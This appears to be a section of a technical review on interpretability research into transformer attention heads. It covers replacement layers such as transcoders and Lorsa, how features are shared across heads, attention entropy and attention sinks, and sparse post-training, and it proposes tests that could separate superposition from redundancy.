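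They concluded that attentional features probably form a continuum, from rules that move a single dimension to rules that copy large parts of the residual stream. The smooth distribution also makes it hard to test for superposition by comparing the number of clusters with the number of heads, because no cluster count stands out as the right one.

The team also tested whether it makes sense to treat where a head attends and what it moves as one unit. They trained an encoder purely as a sparse autoencoder, ignoring attention, and then moved its features through single heads. The resulting features were harder to interpret than those from an ordinary single-head transcoder. This approach needed somewhat fewer active features at high error, but otherwise did no better or substantially worse. This suggests that the two halves of an attentional feature depend on each other, so a method based only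 on what heads move could group the content incorrectly.

### Features shared between layers

A job could also be split among heads in different layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with attention value autoencoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the value vectors of several heads joined end to end. A value vector is what a head reads from a source position before it applies its attention weights. They trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both layers together, choosing these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads.

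The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate autoencoders combined to reach the same error. With the same number of active features, its normalized error was about 0.3 lower. The team considers this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

It is less clear that the joint autoencoder's lower feature count shows a computation shared between heads in different layers. If an early layer writes "this text is in French" into the residual stream, the feature may still be there at layers 4 and 10, and heads in both layers may read it for unrelated purposes. The separate autoencoders would each learn the feature, so it would be counted twice, while the joint one would learn it only once. If the two layers read exactly the same features, the total would fall by half, which is about what the team found.

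Value vectors also contain no information about where a head attends. To tell a shared computation from a shared input, one could take positions where the feature is active and check whether the heads in both layers attend to them from the same destinations, and whether later layers use the heads' outputs together. If the heads only share an input, there is no reason to expect this agreement.

### Low-rank sparse attention

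*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, or low-rank sparse attention, a method for training a replacement attention layer that learns its own attention patterns. A Lorsa layer has hundreds of times as many heads as the original, and this report calls them units. Each unit reads one direction from the source positions and writes one direction at the destination. A unit's output at any destination is therefore a single number times a fixed vector, and the layer keeps only the units with the largest numbers.

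| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |

In the Pythia version, each group of 64 units shares one QK circuit and therefore one attention pattern, which makes the group much like an ordinary head with a sparsity limit on its output.

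Individual units can be very specific. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number all three respond to.

In tests on one of the models, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. Its error is generally higher than that of a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, but its task is harder because it has to compute the output from the layer's input, whereas an autoencoder is given the output it has to reproduce. Most of the units never became active, so the counts in the table overstate how many the layer uses.

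He and colleagues measured interpretability by having GPT-4o explain each unit from examples and then use the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, Lorsa units scored higher than autoencoder features in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

### Matching units to the original heads

To find out which original heads a unit comes from, He and colleagues write each original head's output as a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The weights show how much of each unit the head supplies. A plain dot product would give misleading results because the units' directions overlap.

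For example, suppose two units are active, with outputs u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Two original heads produce

- head A: (1.3, 0.4) = 1 · u₁ + 0.5 · u₂
- head B: (0.3, 0.4) = 0 · u₁ + 0.5 · u₂

The first unit comes entirely from head A, and the second comes equally from both heads. The dot product of head B's output with u₁ is 0.3, so using the dot product to measure each head's contribution would wrongly attribute part of the first unit to head B.

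He and colleagues averaged these contributions over more than a million tokens for every unit in Pythia-160M. They then found the smallest number of heads that together supplied over 90% of each unit.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
| --- | --- |
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

According to the paper's main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads. In the breakdown above, which comes from the appendix, about half are spread over more than one head. The 25% matches the share that needs three or more heads, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

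The threshold affects the count, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as coming from two. Averaging over texts also affects it. A unit that comes entirely from head A in code and entirely from head B in prose could have the same average as one that always comes from both. Counting the heads separately for each token would distinguish these cases.

Another result from the paper suggests that attention patterns other than those of the original heads matter less than the breakdown implies. He and colleagues fixed the QK weights to those of the original heads, so every unit had to use the pattern of one original head, as in the single-head transcoder. Unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%.

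This could be consistent with the transcoder result. Jermyn and colleagues measured how many more features were needed to reach the same error, while He and colleagues measured how much the error rose with the same number of active units. If doubling the number of active units lowered Lorsa's error by 9%, the rise to 12.4% would correspond to a factor of two, but if doubling lowered it by much more, Lorsa's penalty would be smaller than the transcoder's. The two experiments also used different models.

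He and colleagues also varied the number of separate QK circuits. Having more units share each circuit did little harm until there were fewer circuits than heads in the original layer. If the layer had many more rules for where to attend than it has heads, we might expect the harm to begin while there were still more circuits than heads. But each QK circuit in Lorsa has at least 64 dimensions, so it may hold several rules.

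### Later work on Lorsa

In a later version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report induction units that work on characters rather than whole tokens. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) addresses the inactive units. Attention outputs occupy only part of the available space, so units with random starting directions may point largely outside that part. The paper instead assigns a group of units to each original head, starts them inside the space that head uses, and copies their initial query and key weights from it. This sharply reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved reconstruction.

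The choice of starting point could also affect the estimate of spread, because units that start out tied to one head may stay tied to it. Counting the heads per unit again with both starting points would show how much the estimate depends on training.

According to the project page of its software library *Llamascopium*, the OpenMOSS team introduced complete replacement models in February 2026, which use Lorsa in place of the attention layers and transcoders in place of the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that applies them to Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa unit, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to where the unit attends.

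### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders and Lorsa both train new parts to imitate a layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead splits the original weights. Its method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 subcomponents,

W ≈ Σ U_c · V_cᵀ

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and U_c is what it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which leaves room for features in superposition. A separate term holds whatever the sum misses.

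Many such sums are possible, so training favours those that need few subcomponents on each input. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position, and a penalty keeps these estimates low. The method then weakens or removes the subcomponents labelled unimportant, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to disrupt the model's predictions most. The predictions should barely change.

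The target language model had 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 working subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Removing random combinations of unimportant subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of a search for damaging combinations, but failed badly after 160.

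Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, but this is only weak evidence that the heads share computation. A subcomponent's vector U_c has 768 entries, 128 for each of the six heads, and nothing in training specifically pushes the entries for five of the heads to exactly zero. Some subcomponents are also fairly concentrated in a few heads. For example, one that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in one head, less in a second and a negligible amount in the other four.

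An intervention in the second layer gives better evidence. One query subcomponent there matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%, and together they make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour.

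A single change to the weights therefore disrupts the same behaviour in several heads. But the result doesn't show that those heads depend on one another. If each head separately learned to attend to recent tokens by reading a direction that is active almost everywhere, their query weights would all have the same V_c and differ only in U_c. One rank-1 subcomponent could then hold the query weights for all six heads. The penalty depends on the number of subcomponents, regardless of how many heads each one covers, so the method would tend to combine them.

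The paper reports a related problem, in which some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along V_c or against it. One could check for this kind of merging by removing each head's part of the query subcomponent in turn. If the heads work independently, the effects on later layers should roughly add up. If later layers depend on a particular combination of the heads' outputs, the effect of removing two parts together should not be predictable from the effects of removing each one alone.

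The paper also avoids calling its findings superposition, since a layer can distribute its computations over several heads without having more computations than heads.

### Several heads may do the same job

Heads can share a feature because they duplicate one another. He et al. show a Lorsa unit for Pythia-160M that performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so the unit may simply combine two heads that make the same prediction.

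Removing the heads separately and then together can help distinguish duplication from superposition. In duplication, each head alone provides enough of the signal, so removing either one should have little effect, while removing both should eliminate the behaviour. In superposition, each head also writes unwanted content that the other cancels, so removing one should produce a specific error, as in the hand-built example where the model predicted 4 instead of 6 after losing its second head. Later heads may compensate for the loss, so measuring the layer's output directly is safer than relying on the final prediction.

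*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared the parts of the residual stream that different heads read and write when they attend to recent tokens. The overlap was mostly close to what random matrices would give, or somewhat lower for reading. The heads therefore seem to move largely different information.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives some evidence that models don't need to spread their behaviour across so many heads. After extra training made the language model OLMo's attention sparse, substantially fewer heads accounted for 90% of its behaviour on a copying task. An earlier test with GPT-2 gave the same result. The original models may have used several heads redundantly, or the extra training may have moved the behaviour into fewer heads. One could find out which by taking the original model and, without retraining it, removing the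 heads that the sparse model no longer needs.

### The content may not fit in one head

Some tasks need more dimensions than one head has. Copying everything in a 768-dimensional residual stream from the previous token would take six heads of 128 dimensions each. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that several heads may attend to recent tokens because together they can read more than one could.

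Even a Lorsa unit or a transcoder feature, which moves a single direction and would easily fit in one head, might be spread across several heads if they divide the residual stream so that each carries only part of that direction. Suppose the 12 heads of a Pythia layer copied everything from one position, with each head handling its own 64 of the 768 dimensions. A feature in a random direction would have about a twelfth of its squared length in each head's part. By He and colleagues' 90% threshold, it would typically count as spread over 11 heads, even though the heads had identical attention patterns and caused no interference.

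Half of the units in Pythia come mainly from one head, so most of the layer can't work this way. Units that draw on many heads might. If they do, those heads should attend to the same positions whenever the unit is active, read from nearly orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, and together carry more dimensions than one head can. Removing one head should delete part of the content without adding errors elsewhere. Under superposition, at least some of the heads would have different attention patterns, and removing one would introduce errors.

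### The division between heads may be arbitrary

Two heads with the same attention pattern act as one, so training can move content from one to the other without changing any prediction, as long as neither exceeds its rank. A feature split 50–50 between them in one model might be split 90–10 in another that computes the same function.

One test is to train the same model several times from different random starting points. If the layers compute the same things but divide them differently among their heads, we can learn little about how the model works from the spread of a particular feature. A similar spread every time would suggest that it serves some purpose, though training could also tend to produce the same arbitrary division.

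A second test is to look for a new set of heads, no larger than the original, that gives each attentional feature its own head and leaves the layer's output unchanged. In the factored-process example, two heads with pure patterns can replace the two with mixed patterns. No such set exists if the layer has more independent attentional features than heads.

The second test is hard to run because the result depends on how we count features. In a transcoder, every pattern is a mixture of the original heads' patterns, so the number of linearly independent patterns can never exceed the number of heads. We would have to count distinct mixtures instead, but the distribution of cluster sizes is smooth and gives no clear threshold for treating two mixtures as distinct. Small differences may also be unimportant, as when two heads served three factors almost perfectly in the factored-process calculation.

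### The replacement may not work like the original

A replacement for a layer can reproduce the layer's output without using the same parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures both how closely a replacement matches an MLP layer's activations and how well the model predicts text with the replacement in place. Transcoders matched the activations about as well as some sparse versions built from the original neurons, but they changed the model's predictions substantially more. The paper argues that many transcoder features are really single neurons. Nobody has shown the same for attention heads, but the possibility is a reason to check whether features that seem to need several heads can be traced back to one.

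Replacements should also predict what happens when researchers change the original model. If Lorsa attributes 60% of a unit to head A and 40% to head B, removing head A from the original layer should reduce the output along that unit's direction by about 60%, after allowing for overlap with other units. Removing heads that contribute nothing to the unit should leave that output unchanged. Large disagreements on new text would suggest that the spread comes from the replacement, not the original model. Training the replacement several times would also help show whether the same units appear with the same heads.

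Passing this test would establish that the original heads share a unit, but it wouldn't show superposition. For that, we would also want to see the crosstalk predicted by the model with five features in two heads, where one feature's attention pattern moves content through another feature's OV circuit. Researchers could look for texts in which only the first feature should be active, place the second feature's content at the attended position, and check whether the shared heads move that content too. If they do, and other heads in the layer partly cancel the moved content, that would be much stronger evidence for superposition than the number of heads alone.

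## Does the spread of a head's attention affect how many jobs it does?

The censuses of heads and the work on replacement layers don't show whether heads that spread their attention more widely do more jobs, as we would expect if diffuse attention allows a head to do more. To check this, we need to measure each head's spread, but the usual measure, entropy, is misleading for many heads.

### How concentrated attention is in trained models

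Most heads fall between one-hot and even attention. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports the attention entropy of 100 heads in a transformer that runs the same five blocks of layers six times. Only 2 heads had an entropy below 1.0 (under 3 effective positions), and 7 had an entropy above 4.0 (more than 55). The paper classed 86 heads as general because they fitted none of its narrower categories. One head that attends mainly to the previous token had an entropy of 0.30 (about 1.3 positions), while a very broad one had 4.87 (about 130). Each head behaved similarly across all six runs, and the average entropy changed little, from 3.00 to 2.77 to 2.82.

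Spread also varies by layer. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), average entropy ranged from about 1.0 in the most concentrated layer to 2.8 in layer 1, the most diffuse. If those figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 3 and 16 positions. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also found that entropy fell with depth in some of its models, and warns that a low value doesn't identify what a head attends to. If the number of roles also changes with depth, it could correlate with spread across a whole model even if neither affects the other.

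Text length matters too, and dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of positions, N, doesn't fully correct for it. Two heads with the same normalized entropy can still average over very different numbers of tokens if the texts differ in length. A normalized value of 0.5 corresponds to √N effective positions, which is 10 in a text of 100 tokens and 100 in a text of 10,000.

Some published figures describe whole layers, so we can't use them to learn about single heads. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer before computing the entropy. If 12 heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but their averaged pattern has an entropy of 2.48, the same as a single head that spreads its attention evenly over 12 tokens.

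### Attention sinks

*From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes a group of heads whose attention is so concentrated that its entropy always stays below about 0.00001. Such a head puts less than a millionth of its weight outside its top position. It could be precisely retrieving one important word or doing almost nothing.

An idle head still has to put its attention weight somewhere, usually on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text that starts with the same marker. Training can give this constant vector a fairly high score and make W_OV map it to something close to zero. The head then attends to the first token unless another token scores higher.

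In the theoretical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. The softmax-1 variant reduces this problem by adding 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one.

We can correct for sinks by leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest, or by weighting each position by the size of the vector the head moves from it, as Elhage and colleagues suggest:

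share(t,s) = A(t,s) · |W_OV · x(s)| / Σ A(t,u) · |W_OV · x(u)|

We then compute the entropy of these shares. The table below compares the measures for three made-up heads. The vector from the first token has length 0.05, and the vectors from all other tokens have length 1.

| Attention pattern | Effective positions, raw | Without the first token | Weighted by size | Weight outside the first token |
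| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 on the first token, 0.01 on each of ten others | 1.7 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 on the first token, 0.0001 on each of ten others | 1.0 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 on the first token, 0.99 on one other | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

All three heads look nearly one-hot by raw entropy. Leaving out the first token shows that the first head averages over ten words, but it gives the same result for the second head, which is almost idle. Weighting by size separates these two but gives similar values for the second and third heads, although the third moves far more. The last column is needed to tell the second and third apart.

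*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare what concentrated and diffuse heads contribute. It picked out heads of the language model Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy was consistently high or consistently low across 11 tasks. The high-entropy heads attended selectively to tokens throughout the text, and disabling them hurt the model most. But most of the low-entropy heads acted as sinks, so the study partly compares working heads with idle ones. It doesn't show that a diffuse head does more than a one-hot head that fetches something useful.

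### Relating spread to roles

Chen and colleagues measured how much heads matter, not how many roles they have. Other studies relate entropy to the model's answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) averages entropy over all heads in each of six models and compares it with problem difficulty. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) keeps a separate value for each head and trains a classifier on these values to predict whether an answer is right. Its form of entropy is the logarithm of the inverse of the sum of squared weights, so it is closely related to our second measure of spread.

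*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) comes closer to measuring how much a head does by estimating the complexity of what each head in a small model has learned. By the end of training, ranking the heads by complexity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the model's performance dropped when the researchers replaced their outputs. However, a complex head could still have only one elaborate job.

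Changing the function that produces the weights gives some evidence about specialization. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) compares softmax with two functions that can give positions a weight of exactly zero. When the researchers scored heads on one role, no softmax head reached 80%, but two heads did with each of the sparse functions, and the best reached 89.8%. In the theoretical model with softmax-1, removing heads after training suggested that the heads that contributed to performance were strongly specialized. Both results fit the idea that heads specialize more when they can ignore irrelevant positions, but a head that scores highly on one role may also have others.

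We could test the relation between a head's spread of attention and its number of jobs directly in GPT-2 Small, because Kissane and colleagues' census covers all 144 of its heads. The test would compare the size-weighted spread of the 14 heads that seemed to have one role with the spread of the other 130, allowing for differences between layers. With just 14 heads in one group, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

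Oskin's census of Mistral-7B isn't suitable for this test. The operations it counts depend only on where a head attends, so their number would correlate with spread by definition.

Even a good count of each head's jobs would answer only part of the question if we compared it with the head's average attention entropy. Diffuse attention matters when jobs that require attending to different positions occur at the same destination, so we would have to measure the spread at those destinations.

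### Making attention sparse after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* intervenes more directly, removing most of a trained model's attention connections to see what changes. The method adds a gate for every destination-source pair in each head. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key, and a closed gate sets that connection to exactly zero. The method doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so a head with all its gates closed writes nothing.

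Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss at or below a target τ:

minimize Σ (expected open gates in each layer), subject to loss ≤ τ

A multiplier λ enforces the limit. Training minimizes the number of open gates plus λ · (loss − τ). λ rises when the loss is above the target τ, so training puts more weight on prediction, and falls when the loss is below τ, so training closes more gates.

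| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per text | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Connections per head at each destination | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The last row is an estimate that assumes the percentages count only positions a head is allowed to attend to. Both models finished within 0.01 of their target loss.

In GPT-2, a typical head now moves nothing to most destinations. Each token receives only about ten connections from all 144 heads combined, yet the model predicts text almost as well as before. So GPT-2 doesn't need much diffuse attention on texts of 64 tokens.

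That may not hold for longer texts. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. It kept about 0.4% of its connections and did about as well as a dense version on two retrieval tasks (0.919 against 0.918 on one, 0.922 against 0.925 on the other). But in a text of 8,192 tokens, 0.4% is about 16 connections per head at each destination, so a head can still average over many tokens.

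Attention sinks also declined sharply. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers. In the sparse version, it appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward. A head with no information to move can close its gates instead of attending to the first token. This lowers the training penalty, which counts a connection to the first token the same as any other.

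The researchers next looked for the smallest set of heads that explains 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Copying a string of letters took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. On other tasks in GPT-2 and OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

These figures count the heads that take part in each job, but we want to know how many jobs each head does. Suppose a model has 12 heads and 12 jobs, and each job uses 6 heads. That makes 72 pairings of a job with a head, or an average of 6 jobs per head. If each job then needs only 2 heads, there are 24 pairings, or 2 jobs per head if they are spread evenly. But if 8 heads become inactive, the remaining 4 still average 6 jobs each. The researchers found that several heads in sparse GPT-2 looked almost entirely inactive on one prompt, so an average over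 all the heads could hide how many jobs the active ones do.

The extra training updated all of GPT-2's weights, so the MLPs or earlier layers may also have taken over work that attention heads used to do. The training did more than remove unnecessary parts from the original circuits. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original models overlapped by only about 40–50%. Even heads in the same place mostly attended to different tokens. Their strongest connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

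Some of the original heads may also have been redundant. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, removing the relevant heads had about 30 times more effect in the 14-million-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one, possibly because the larger model has 16 times as many heads, some with overlapping functions. If sparse training removes such duplicates, each job uses fewer heads without any remaining head becoming simpler.

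Counting the roles of the active heads in the sparse model would help settle this. If those heads had as many unrelated roles as before, the roles could not depend on diffuse attention.

### Heads that stop short of one-hot attention

Spread may also be a side effect of having many jobs. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 8 heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image to label. The characters come from 12,800 classes, and one of the first two images always has the same class as the third.

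By the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the third image to its correct label and copy it. They do this even when the researchers put the label next to the wrong image, and the model is then right 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. The heads have therefore learned something like a skip-trigram for each class: if the class's label appeared earlier and the current input is an image of that class, they predict that label.

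These heads never put all their attention on the correct label, and their responses differ from one input to another. Singh and colleagues suspect that the skip-trigrams are in superposition, because there are so many classes and only 64 dimensions and 8 heads. They call their evidence preliminary.

If the skip-trigrams are in superposition, a head's attention spreads because its matches are noisy, not because spreading lets it do more jobs. When the researchers set one head's attention by hand and used only that head's output, accuracy rose as they moved weight from the wrong label to the right one. Attention on the wrong label therefore reduced accuracy, at least on this task.

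The estimate from the random-sum construction suggests that crowding is plausible. If each head has 8 dimensions, as is usual in this design, noise becomes as large as the signal at 64 × 8, or 512, pairs per head. Eight heads could then hold 4,096 pairs, well below 12,800. But the model learns its embeddings, so it could place each label's vector close to those of the images in its class. The heads could then use one general rule, finding the label that resembles the image, instead of thousands of separate matches.

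Imperfect attention may also have a simpler cause. If all eight heads attend most to the right label, their combined output is already clear, and sharpening any of them would do little to reduce the training loss. Training the same model on far fewer classes would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads' attention still wasn't one-hot, crowding would not be the main cause.

The same experiment shows that a head's job depends partly on earlier layers. Early in training, the second-layer heads did induction, using the label pairings in the input. Later they used the pairings stored in the weights. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model, those versions still did induction. The main change during training was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.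 The second-layer heads could therefore do either job with the same weights.

### Average attention and context-specific attention

A head that attends broadly may be combining information chosen for a particular text, or it may be treating each word as it usually does. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) distinguish these possibilities in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They first measure how much attention each type of token gives to every other type on average, when both are present. For a new text, they take the averages for its tokens, rescale them to sum to one, and multiply each resulting weight by the average vector the head moves from that token.

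The result is the output we would expect from the head if its output depended only on which tokens were present, not on their order or context. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this prediction and the head's real output.

In the "old red car" example, suppose "car" on average gives "old" and "red" 0.2 of its attention each and itself 0.1. Rescaled, these become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the predicted output is 0.4 for age and 0.4 for colour. The real output was 0.3 and 0.6, a deviation of about 0.05 that comes entirely from unusual attention. If "red" had also picked up unusual content from the surrounding text, that would have added a second part to the deviation.

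Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by a version of this measure that averages over many texts before comparing, so errors specific to one text tend to cancel.

| Head | Where it attends | Rank out of 144 | What it moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | Usually the previous token | 2 | That token's position in the text |
| 1.10 | Widely across the text | 7 | The positions of the tokens |
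| 5.5 | The token after an earlier copy | 9 | That token, for induction |
| 2.5 | Always the previous token | Near the bottom | Information about the previous token |

The ranking doesn't follow the spread of attention. Heads 1.2 and 2.5 both attend mainly to the previous token but rank at opposite ends because they move different things. Head 1.10 spreads its attention widely and ranks high, close to an induction head that attends to a single token.

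Head 1.10 is diffuse but may be quite specialized. Among destinations with the same token, at least 90% of the variation in its output lies in the directions GPT-2 uses for position. But this figure leaves out anything the head always writes for a given token, so the head could have another job.

Three other heads that move position attend mainly to the first token. Excluding that token as a sink would hide much of what these heads do. This is another reason to check how much a head moves from the first token before leaving the token out.

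The training results suggest that diffuse attention is often only a head's starting state. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the average attention a head gave to different token types initially varied by a factor of only about 1.5. By the end of training it varied by a factor of more than 20, although some heads barely changed. For about the first 100 training steps, Adler and colleagues could replace the heads' outputs with the average predictions for the 1,000 most common tokens without increasing the loss. At that stage the heads attended broadly but did almost no useful work that depended on context.

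A head that deviates little from its average can still carry many features, such as the topic and language of a passage, and a single unusual job could produce a large deviation by itself. The size of the deviation therefore doesn't show how many jobs a head has.

To find context-specific jobs in a diffuse head, we could collect its deviations as vectors and check whether they fall into unrelated groups. We would also have to check that the deviations matter to the model. GPT-2's attention was further from its average on random tokens than on ordinary text (the attention part of the deviation was 0.22 compared with 0.18). But replacing the heads' outputs with the average predictions raised the loss by 2.36 on ordinary text and lowered it by 0.82 on random tokens.
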